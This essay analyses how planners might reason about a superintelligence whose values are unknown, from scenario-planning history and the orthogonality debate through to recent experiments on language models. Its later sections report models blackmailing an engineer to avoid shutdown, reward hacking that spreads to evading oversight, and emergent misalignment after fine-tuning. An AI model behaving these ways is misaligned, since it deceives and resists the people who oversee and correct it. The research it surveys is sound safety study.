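# Scenario Analysis of Superintelligence When Its Values Are Unknown

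## The task: planning for a superintelligence whose values are unknown

Scenario analysis is a way of planning for a future that nobody can forecast well. The analyst describes several ways events could go, then checks how each available plan would fare in each. This article covers its use in planning for a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. Governments and companies have to decide whether, when and how to build one, and they have to decide before anyone knows what it would try to achieve.

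A system's motives, or values (used interchangeably here), are what it ultimately tries to bring about. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. His example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill in tax forms, but people with very different lives all do it because the trouble caused by failing to would get in the way of whatever else they want.

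Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a system could excel at all three and use them to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. The thesis is only about what is possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely or, as Bostrom notes, that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence the goal they had chosen. Some philosophers reject the thesis, for reasons covered in the next section. If it is true, we cannot conclude that a superintelligence will want what wise people want just because it is very intelligent.

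### Forecasts, scenarios and degrees of ignorance

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A scenario describes one way the future could go, and a planner can test plans against it without assigning it a probability. For example, a family that works through what would happen if its main earner lost their job may find that its savings would last six weeks, which is useful to know however likely the job loss is.

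The right tool for a problem depends on how much the planner knows. Under risk, the planner knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, like a commuter whose train has run late one morning in ten for years. Under uncertainty, the planner knows the outcomes but not the probabilities. On the first day of a new bus route, the same commuter knows that the bus may come on time, late or not at all, but has no record from which to estimate the odds. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. For example, a couple choosing a house for the next forty years might not know what will drive the town's fortunes, and might disagree about how likely the town is to grow and whether growth would be good.

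Planning for a superintelligence is much more like the house than the train. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, points out that many of the central questions about advanced AI have no obvious set of similar cases. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They still see some value in forecasts, since trends in computing power and investment are somewhat informative. But they advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when a given system will arrive. Their paper is mostly about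 the timing of human-level AI, and planners for a superintelligence also face uncertainty about what the system would want.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Scenario planning emerged after the Second World War. Mitchell credits its refinement to Herman Kahn in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, and was best known for his work on thermonuclear war, which had no past cases to count. He defined a scenario in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, and said explicitly that it was not a way to predict the future. Kahn meant scenarios to break the habit of picturing the year 2000 as 1965 with small changes, to make analysts work through details that abstract discussion lets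 them skip, and to supply artificial case histories where real ones were scarce.

RAND's researchers also ran political games in the 1950s, in which teams played national governments in a crisis described in a written scenario. The researchers who reported on the games did not find that they could use them to forecast political developments with any confidence. The main benefit was a better list of research questions. *Scenario Designs* (deLeon, 1973) recounts this and adds a warning that advocates of the method tend to overlook. Scholars had drawn lessons about the spread of nuclear weapons from a well-known simulation in which many countries acquired the bomb at the same time, which is not how it happened. A scenario doesn't need a probability, but if someone bases a policy on it, its assumptions must be accurate enough to support that policy.

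Pierre Wack, an economist at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, made the method famous in business. He also changed its form. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), Kahn's scenario was a path from the present, while Wack's was an alternative future state, regardless of the steps that led there. Wack argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that people come to trust forecasts because they are often right, since tomorrow usually resembles today, but that forecasts fail at the large shifts, when planners most need them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack proposed that planners stop looking for a better forecast and make uncertainty part of their reasoning.

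Wack's first attempts failed. For Shell's French company, he combined two unknowns, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the oil market, into four scenarios, but these led managers to no decisions they hadn't already considered. A later set for Shell's top management covered a wide range of internally consistent futures and also prompted no action. The work improved when the planners asked what each oil-producing country stood to gain. They concluded that Iran, whose reserves would soon begin to fall, would switch from expanding output to raising prices. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. In September 1972, the team showed management a set of scenarios in which the oil supply was disrupted in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

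The evidence for this success comes largely from Wack and from Shell, and Wack himself reports that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. The planners' method is a bigger problem when applied to superintelligence. Wack could put himself in the position of the Iranian government because he knew roughly what governments want, but nobody can do that with a system whose values are unknown.

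### Is the future beyond superintelligence unknowable?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought the difficulty went much deeper than the actor being unfamiliar. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) starts from an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point at which "our old models must be discarded", and compared the gap between the coming era and the human past to the gap between humans and the lower animals. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully now felt "an opaque wall across the future". In another remark, which his critics quoted against him, he said that things beyond that point are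 "completely unknowable".

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Many of the commenters criticized the claim of unknowability.

Bostrom, one of the thirteen, noted how strong that claim is. On Vinge's view people do not merely lack knowledge of the world after superintelligence; they cannot have it. But then they would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not anticipate what any present action would do to the world that followed. Vinge's own essay is open to this objection. He wrote there that people are free to set the initial conditions and so to make events less harmful than they might be, which presupposes some idea of which conditions lead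 where. (He did concede that the right nudge may not be clear.)

The objection gives a good practical reason to plan, but it isn't evidence that the future is predictable. Effort spent on steering is wasted if Vinge's strong claim is true but may matter a great deal if the claim is false, so a planner does better to proceed as though it were false. This reasoning doesn't fully settle whether to delay, because someone who believed the strong claim could still argue for delay on the ground that they prefer a familiar world to a wholly unknown one.

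Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued that the future is to some degree predictable whenever there is reason to think some possibilities are more likely than others, and that the easiest way to find such a reason is to rule some possibilities out. Physics offers examples. Signalling faster than light would make it possible to send messages into the past, which is one reason to think no machine will do it. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. So people can learn about the limits on future technologies without knowing what those technologies will be. Nielsen admitted that limits of this kind are not the most interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about social and political institutions.

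In his own comment, Hanson criticized the analogy with animals. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem to have no capacity for abstract thought. Humans have that capacity, so they may be able to understand the general nature of far more capable minds.

In his reply, Vinge retreated to a weaker claim about forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still had an intuition in favour of the strong version but admitted he had no decisive argument for it, and he thought scenarios could show which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. That September, in a message to the discussion list, Hanson (1998, *Singularity*) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. Few participants still defended total unpredictability, but the group had not settled which things are predictable.

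### Actions, motives and outcomes

"Can we predict it?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions: whether people can predict the system's actions, its motives, and the outcome for the world. The answers can differ. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster knows the grandmaster's motive and can be almost certain of the result, but probably can't predict the moves. A passer-by can predict that a stranger will leave a burning building without knowing what the stranger wants in life. Knowing the motive also may not be enough to predict the outcome. Bostrom observed in 1998 that even if people knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, they might be unable to work out what the universe would then look like.

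Most of Vinge's case concerns a superintelligence's actions. Faster progress, and minds that can merge and copy parts of themselves, are good reasons to doubt that people could follow what it was doing step by step, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they could understand its motives. In his 1998 reply, Vinge sketched a creature whose deciding part is not much deeper than a human mind but draws on a vast unconscious apparatus. Such a creature might have aims that people could understand and pursue them by means that no human would have found.

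The chess example is of limited comfort, because the beginner can predict defeat only by knowing that the grandmaster is trying to win. The same kind of prediction is not possible for a system whose values are unknown, which leaves two approaches. One is to learn something about its motives from who builds it and how. Bostrom's 1998 "track hypothesis", that the future will settle towards whatever the dominant value favours, depends on doing so. The other is to look for claims that hold whatever the motives are, such as Nielsen's physical limits and Bostrom's later argument that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal.

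### What a useful list would have to do

Neither route is likely to identify a single future, so the planner needs a list of possible ones. The list must cover the possibilities, distinguish those that call for different decisions, and be short enough to use.

These requirements conflict. Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commenters, proposed collecting every scenario about the Singularity, including those in which it never happens, identifying the assumptions on which they differ, and making each one an axis of a grid. Empty cells would show which scenarios nobody had yet developed. Vinge found this attractive for such a subject, but remarked that some scenario work is powerful because it concentrates on three or four cases plus a few wildcards. Grids also grow quickly as variables are added. Convergence Analysis describes one study of AI and European competition law whose five variables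 yield 486 combinations, and another on the risks of advanced AI whose 14 variables yield 15,116,544. It says people can usually reason straightforwardly about only around four to six variables. Wack later thought that the six scenarios he had shown Shell's management in 1972 had been "far too many".

A list of scenarios can be short and cover every possibility without being useful for planning. "It goes well or it does not" covers everything, but it puts a system that ignores people in the same class as one that deceives them, and those two probably need different precautions. A class should be split when the best decision would differ among its members. Many differences do not affect that decision and can be ignored. A system devoted to counting sand and one devoted to calculating the digits of pi have unrelated final goals, but if both would treat people the same way, and the same safeguards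 would work on both, a planner does not need to list them separately. An unlimited variety of motives may therefore reduce to a manageable number of cases.

The number of classes needed depends on who is deciding. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts can reach different conclusions because their aims, constraints and options differ. A government that can only permit or forbid a project may need very few classes, while a laboratory that also chooses how to train, test and confine the system will need more.

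## Judging the arguments that its motives cannot be predicted

People who call a superintelligence unpredictable are often talking about its actions. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives the most direct proof. If someone could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

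Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, uses "unpredictability" to mean that people cannot "precisely and consistently" foresee the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof therefore takes the motive as given and gives no reason to think that motives are hidden. He also allows that people may predict the system's behaviour better than chance. A person could foresee a tenth of its decisions, or only that it will not switch itself off, without matching its intelligence.

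Whether a person can predict even an agent's actions depends heavily on how they make the prediction. In principle, a patient clerk who was bad at chess could predict a chess program's every move by working through its calculations on paper. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of ideas about AI. The calculations would take the clerk far too long, so the objection matters more to the logic of the proof than in practice. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* restates the proof by comparing the agent's model of its surroundings with the predictor's. The more intelligent agent has the more accurate model, so the predictor would have to reproduce its results using a worse one. A less intelligent predictor might make up for this by being faster, but artificial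 neural networks already run much faster than people.

Vinge's principle, named after Vernor Vinge, is the general claim that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. It is limited to complicated domains because a child who has mastered noughts and crosses can play it about as well as a genius. Chess is complicated enough for the principle to apply. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue.

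Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept all this but deny that it makes the outcome unpredictable. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine playing against the chess program Stockfish 17. They could not predict its moves, but they could easily predict that it would win. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve whatever it is aiming for.

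Predicting that a grandmaster will beat a beginner requires knowing that the grandmaster is trying to win. If someone altered Stockfish so that it tried to lose, a spectator who expected it to win would be wrong. According to Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers reasoned about how it searched through possible continuations of the game and concluded that it was trying to win. Anyone making a similar prediction about a superintelligence would need similar grounds for believing that it had a particular goal.

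Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubt that anyone will know a superintelligence's motives. They consider three possibilities for its utility function, the ranking of outcomes that guides its choices. It might just be a summary of how the system tends to behave, but then nobody could know it without already knowing the behaviour. The system might pick it up in training, but then nobody could be sure that it picked up the intended one. If engineers could write it directly into the system, they would know what it was, but the leading systems do not work like that, and they see no reason to think that this will change soon. If Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, a planner who accepts the chess reply still has to find out the motive.

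### Computability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue for a limit of a more mathematical kind. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Their argument extends this result to harm:

1. Suppose there were a perfect checker, a program that could take any program and any input and correctly report whether running it would harm people.
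2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops and causes none if T runs for ever. So by asking the checker about the new program, anyone could find out whether T stops.
4. Turing proved that no program can find this out for every T. So there is no perfect checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program a general-purpose computer could run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They ask whether people will come to harm, which is a question about outcomes. But they also cite Rice's theorem (1953), which extends the result to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. If having a certain goal is such a property, then no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that goal, and the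 argument bears on motives too.

The best reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The theorem is about a procedure that works on every program, but people deciding whether to run a system need to know only about that system. Similarly, no general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a parallel argument would show that no general method can tell whether a program behaves like a calculator, but people still make reliable calculators.

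Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw part of this reply. They grant that engineers can prove that some programs behave as intended, but only within narrow classes of program, and they think a machine able to tackle epidemics or poverty could not be limited to such a class. CSER answers that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so engineers could in principle build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also follow the steps of any program, but that doesn't make human behaviour unpredictable in principle.

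CSER has the stronger argument. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might reduce the checker's error rate to any level above zero, and few planners need it to be zero. The theorem still matters to anyone who wants a guarantee. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that language models can also simulate any computer program, and they think developers who call a system safe must show that its bad behaviour does not depend on arbitrary computations. CSER concedes that a complex program may in practice have consequences nobody foresaw.

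Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then try to build an argument that applies to one particular system. They assume that no intelligent agent can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated, because the result depends on weighing the reasons. Suppose people had a fairly simple procedure for telling whether a certain superintelligence would do harm. The superintelligence could apply the procedure to itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that no such procedure exists. They admit they have no proof of the assumption but find it intuitively plausible. The assumption is much less plausible for coarse predictions. Someone deciding what to cook for friends may not know whether it will be soup or curry, but can be quite sure it will not be poison, and a prediction about safety is more like the one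 about poison.

### The range of possible minds

Another argument concerns motives directly. Bostrom asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. Even an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. If the orthogonality thesis is also true, knowing that a system is superintelligent doesn't narrow down what it wants. Predicting its motives then seems to mean guessing among countless options.

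The last step fails because orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that writers defend this modest claim and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Some writers try to get from possible to likely by counting possible goals, which is better discussed under probabilities. Many strange animals could exist, but a visitor to a dairy farm can still expect cows. Predictions about a superintelligence can likewise draw on how it comes about, since engineers do not pick minds at random. The range of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that a superintelligence will resemble us, but it doesn't make informed prediction impossible.

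Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the orthogonality thesis itself, at least for the kind of intelligence a superintelligence would have. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which covers the whole human range and includes thinking about whether a goal is worth having. They accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, but argue that a system that far exceeds people in nearly every domain should also exceed them at ethical reflection. A human brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why, and might stop. Müller and Cannon see four ways to deny that a superintelligence would do the same. One could claim that it could not reflect on its goals, that it would not, that it would never revise them, or that it would revise them but fail to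 act on the new ones. They think each claim conflicts with the fact that humans sometimes do all of this.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers these possibilities one at a time. He argues that a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would not be a superintelligence, and that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, since that is what having a goal means. He leaves open how often it would reflect. His disagreement is about whether it would revise its goals. An agent needs a standard to decide whether another goal is better, and until it changes its goal, its only standard is the goal it already has. An AI devoted to making paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. It nearly always wouldn't, so the AI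 would keep its goal.

He does allow exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might capture the paperclip maker and order it to adopt ecosystem protection as its goal. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip maker refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker would agree because doing so leads to more paperclips.

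Häggström's argument works well for an agent with a single, definite final goal. He concedes that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible, which is partly what is in dispute. People do not seem to have one definite goal, and they revise their aims by weighing some of their values against others. Häggström suspects that this flexibility is a symptom of human confusion rather than a sign of intelligence. He may be right, but a superintelligence with similarly mixed values might revise them as people do. Which account fits would depend on how its motives were organised, which nobody knows.

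Müller and Cannon's objection also helps with prediction only if reflection leads different minds to the same goals. If it merely makes goals change, motives become harder to predict. According to Häggström, moral convergence would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent that knows them is moved to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and he calls the combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but does not rule it out.

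If a superintelligence would converge on the true morality, planners would know that it would eventually do what is right, but they would still disagree about what that is. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence would then have moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure. That would include the matter in human bodies, which are not very efficient at producing it.

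Häggström credits a middle position to Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A system's final goal may change as the system reflects. On the orthogonality view, it can settle on almost any goal, while on the moral convergence view it can settle on only one. The middle position is that there might be a moderate number of goals on which it could settle, each attracting systems that start with similar goals. This would help a scenario planner, since a rough idea of a system's starting goal would be enough to predict its final one.

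### When two motives produce the same behaviour

Watching what the system does cannot replace this theory. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to work out what an agent wants. Their paper is about an AI trying to learn what humans want, but the same mathematics applies when humans try to learn what an AI wants.

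In this model, an agent has two parts. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and stands for what the agent wants. A planner, p, turns R into a policy, π, which is a complete rule for what to do, so π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to work out R.

A rational agent at a café picks the drink with the highest reward. An anti-rational agent at the same café has the opposite reward for every drink and always picks the drink with the lowest reward.

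| Agent | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2 | 1 | Highest reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −2 | −1 | Lowest reward | Tea |

A rational agent that prefers tea and an anti-rational agent that prefers coffee both order tea, and they also act alike in every other situation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p would have done with its negative. If p turns the reward function R into the policy π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. More observation cannot distinguish the two agents, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and follow π regardless.

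Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest does not reliably identify the right one. Adding two minus signs takes almost no extra code, so the rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally simple. The explanation "it follows this policy and wants nothing" is also close to the simplest available.

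They also argue that the sensible account of a person, the one other people would recognise, is more complex than these empty ones. This argument is weaker, because they offer it as a conjecture with informal support, and much of that support would seem to count against physics too, where a "law" that lists everything that ever happens can replace any real law. The observer still has the problem of the two minus signs, though, because which of those accounts is shorter may depend on the choice of programming language.

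To break the tie, the observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that someone who knows both an agent's behaviour and how rational it is can work out its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they are partly about what counts as rational and observation can't supply them. People make them constantly and mostly agree, which is why we don't think a drowning man who shouts for help wants to drown. Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This isn't quite true, because human mistakes have patterns. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate and wine.

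A superintelligence may be easier to interpret than a human in this respect, because it is by definition very good at nearly every cognitive task. An observer can reasonably rule out the possibility that it always picks the worst option for its goals. But many goals could still explain a competent agent's behavior in the situations where people have observed it. An assistant who works hard only to be promoted and one who works hard out of loyalty may behave identically until the promotion comes through. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observers can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in a wide enough class of environments. Nobody could do that for a superintelligence, because the class would have to include situations in which people could no longer correct it. A competent system might also notice that people were observing it and change its behavior.

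### Training and self-modification

Developers also know how they trained the system, but this doesn't settle what its goal is either. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. It gets good at this, and its developers conclude that it wants to find red squares. Outside the maze, someone gives it red paint and it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to value standing on red, a goal that would have scored just as well in training.

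*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward something other than what they want, or the system may learn a goal that differs from what they reward. The paper also argues that errors matter more as systems become more capable. If a goal only roughly matches what people want, a weak system that pursues it may do little damage, while a strong one is more likely to push it to extremes where it no longer matches what they want. On this argument, people would need to predict a superintelligence's goal much more accurately than a weaker system's.

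The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, goes further in *The Problem* (2024), claiming that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. The fact that training leaves the goal open is not enough to support this. The robot in the maze might have learned to want red squares after all, and calling that unlikely requires a view about which goals training tends to produce. MIRI's claim is a rough prediction about motives, so anyone who accepts it cannot consistently hold that such motives are wholly unpredictable.

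By contrast, Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that orthogonality does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn mainly by predicting how human-written text continues. Heylighen reasons that because people tend to write what their readers will find acceptable, the models pick up human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory won't suggest human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He adds that these models take their goals from users and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, since they did not evolve by natural selection.

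Heylighen also thinks that an agent with a single goal could not cope with the real world. Even a chess game allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, too many for any computer to examine, and ordinary life allows far more. He argues that intelligent agents need many values at once to judge what is worth considering. But the chess program Stockfish faces those same sequences and pursues one goal extremely well by estimating which positions are promising. Heylighen replies, in effect, that such shortcuts depend on the particular problem and do not carry over to the open world. That may be true, but a system that learned good shortcuts for many problems could presumably use them to pursue one goal, and he gives no strong reason to think otherwise.

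Heylighen's account of values is more persuasive as a reason to expect some human influence on a system's motives than as a reason to worry less. A model can learn what decent people write without caring about decency. Heylighen accepts some of this. He says current systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values, and that a model might blackmail a user's boss to save the user's job unless developers had trained it not to. His argument also depends on superintelligence resembling today's language models, but developers might build it using very different methods.

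Even if training gave a system the intended goal, the goal might not last. MIRI points out that digital systems can modify themselves much faster and more deeply than people can. Bostrom agrees with Häggström that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals, but he lists several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust its promises, or because others wanted it to. It might also change them because it wanted to be a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Or it might drop a part of its values that it almost never needed, to free up storage.

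An agent that wants to keep its goals could still fail to preserve them. If it designs a successor more intelligent than itself, then by Vinge's principle it has to approve the design without foreseeing exactly what the successor will do. Human developers face much the same problem now.

### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom thinks that people can still predict something about a superintelligence's motives in three ways. One is through design. If developers can make a system stably pursue the goal they choose, then anyone who knows who will build it, and what they will want from it, can predict something about its motives before it exists. The arguments about training are the most serious objections to this route, because they give reasons to doubt that developers can do this with current methods. A system that modifies itself also might not keep the goal it was given. Armstrong and Mindermann's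 result means that developers could not confirm success from behaviour alone. The computability argument would rule out a checker that worked on every program, but developers need one only for their own. If they can choose which mind they build, the range of possible minds does not prevent prediction.

A superintelligence's motives might also be predictable if it inherited them from a person. If engineers made a digital copy of a human brain, the copy might keep that person's motives even after they had enhanced its intelligence, though Bostrom warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt its values. The range of possible minds matters little here because the copy starts among human minds, but reflection and self-modification could move it away from them. An observer would also need to know what the original person wanted, which requires assumptions about how rational that person was.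 Heylighen's view of language models suggests a looser kind of inheritance, through text. The doubts about training apply more strongly to this kind, because a system may reproduce the words without the motives behind them.

The remaining way to predict a superintelligence's motives is from convergent instrumental reasons, such as the need of almost any agent to stay in existence long enough to achieve its goal. This method requires very little knowledge of the final goal, so it can still be used despite the breadth of possible minds, the ambiguity of behaviour and the uncertainty of training. Bostrom adds that it becomes more useful as systems become more intelligent, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its real reasons for action. Even Yampolskiy accepts that sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. The serious challenges are Heylighen's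 denial that real intelligence is organised around one overriding goal, and moral convergence, which could give a system moral reasons to hold back. The method also predicts only intermediate aims, so a planner who relied on it alone might foresee that a superintelligence would gather resources but not what it would do with them.

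## Testing motive prediction on present AI models

Predicting a system's motives from its design works only if developers can tell from its training what it will aim at. Nobody has a superintelligence to test this on, but researchers can run many smaller tests on language models. These tests check whether someone who knows how a model was trained can predict what it will do in situations the training did not cover. Developers usually train these models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text in a huge collection of documents. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples, often of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score.

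### Training with unintended effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects other than programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims nobody had intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

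The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of code, but with users who said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. That model showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour, which seems to have depended on what the flawed code implied about the assistant's intentions. This makes sense in hindsight, but researchers whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publication found the results highly surprising.

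Later work suggests that the surprise was partly avoidable. Some questions bring out the misbehaviour much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations (the numbers inside a network as it processes text) on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning. These activations helped to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. A predictor like this presumably has to learn from models that have already gone wrong, so it would be less useful against a new kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule for one narrow task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well without the broad harm, but they did not find a convincing one.

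Other unintended effects are easier to foresee. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, training models on hacks that caused only minor harm raised their rate of successful, seriously harmful hacks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks had a similar structure, so a developer might well have guessed that the rates would rise, though perhaps not by how much. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so a developer who had measured it only in the smaller model would have underestimated it in the larger one.

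### Training with intended effects

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has tried to produce good motives on purpose. In 2025 it placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, then looked for training that would stop this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three temptations: to blackmail someone, to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate at which it gave in after different kinds of extra training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

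| Extra training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The assistant declines a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| It declines and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| It advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

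Training the model on thousands of examples of the right choice, the obvious method, barely reduced its misalignment rate. Training it on examples of an assistant giving advice was much more efficient, even though the assistant in those examples is never tempted itself. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on situations like the test. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misalignment rate rose back to 19%.

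These results show that developers can influence how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, but they are weaker evidence that developers can predict that behavior. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of the data and kept what worked, and they describe both the failure of the obvious method and the success of the advice as surprising. They did predict, and explain in advance, that training on documents about the constitution would help. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

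The training method closest to training on the test also gave the most misleading results. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The blackmail test therefore made Sonnet 4.5's motives look better than they were.

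*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found seven months earlier, because they reported the methods that generalised best out of many and Lindsey was describing the usual result.

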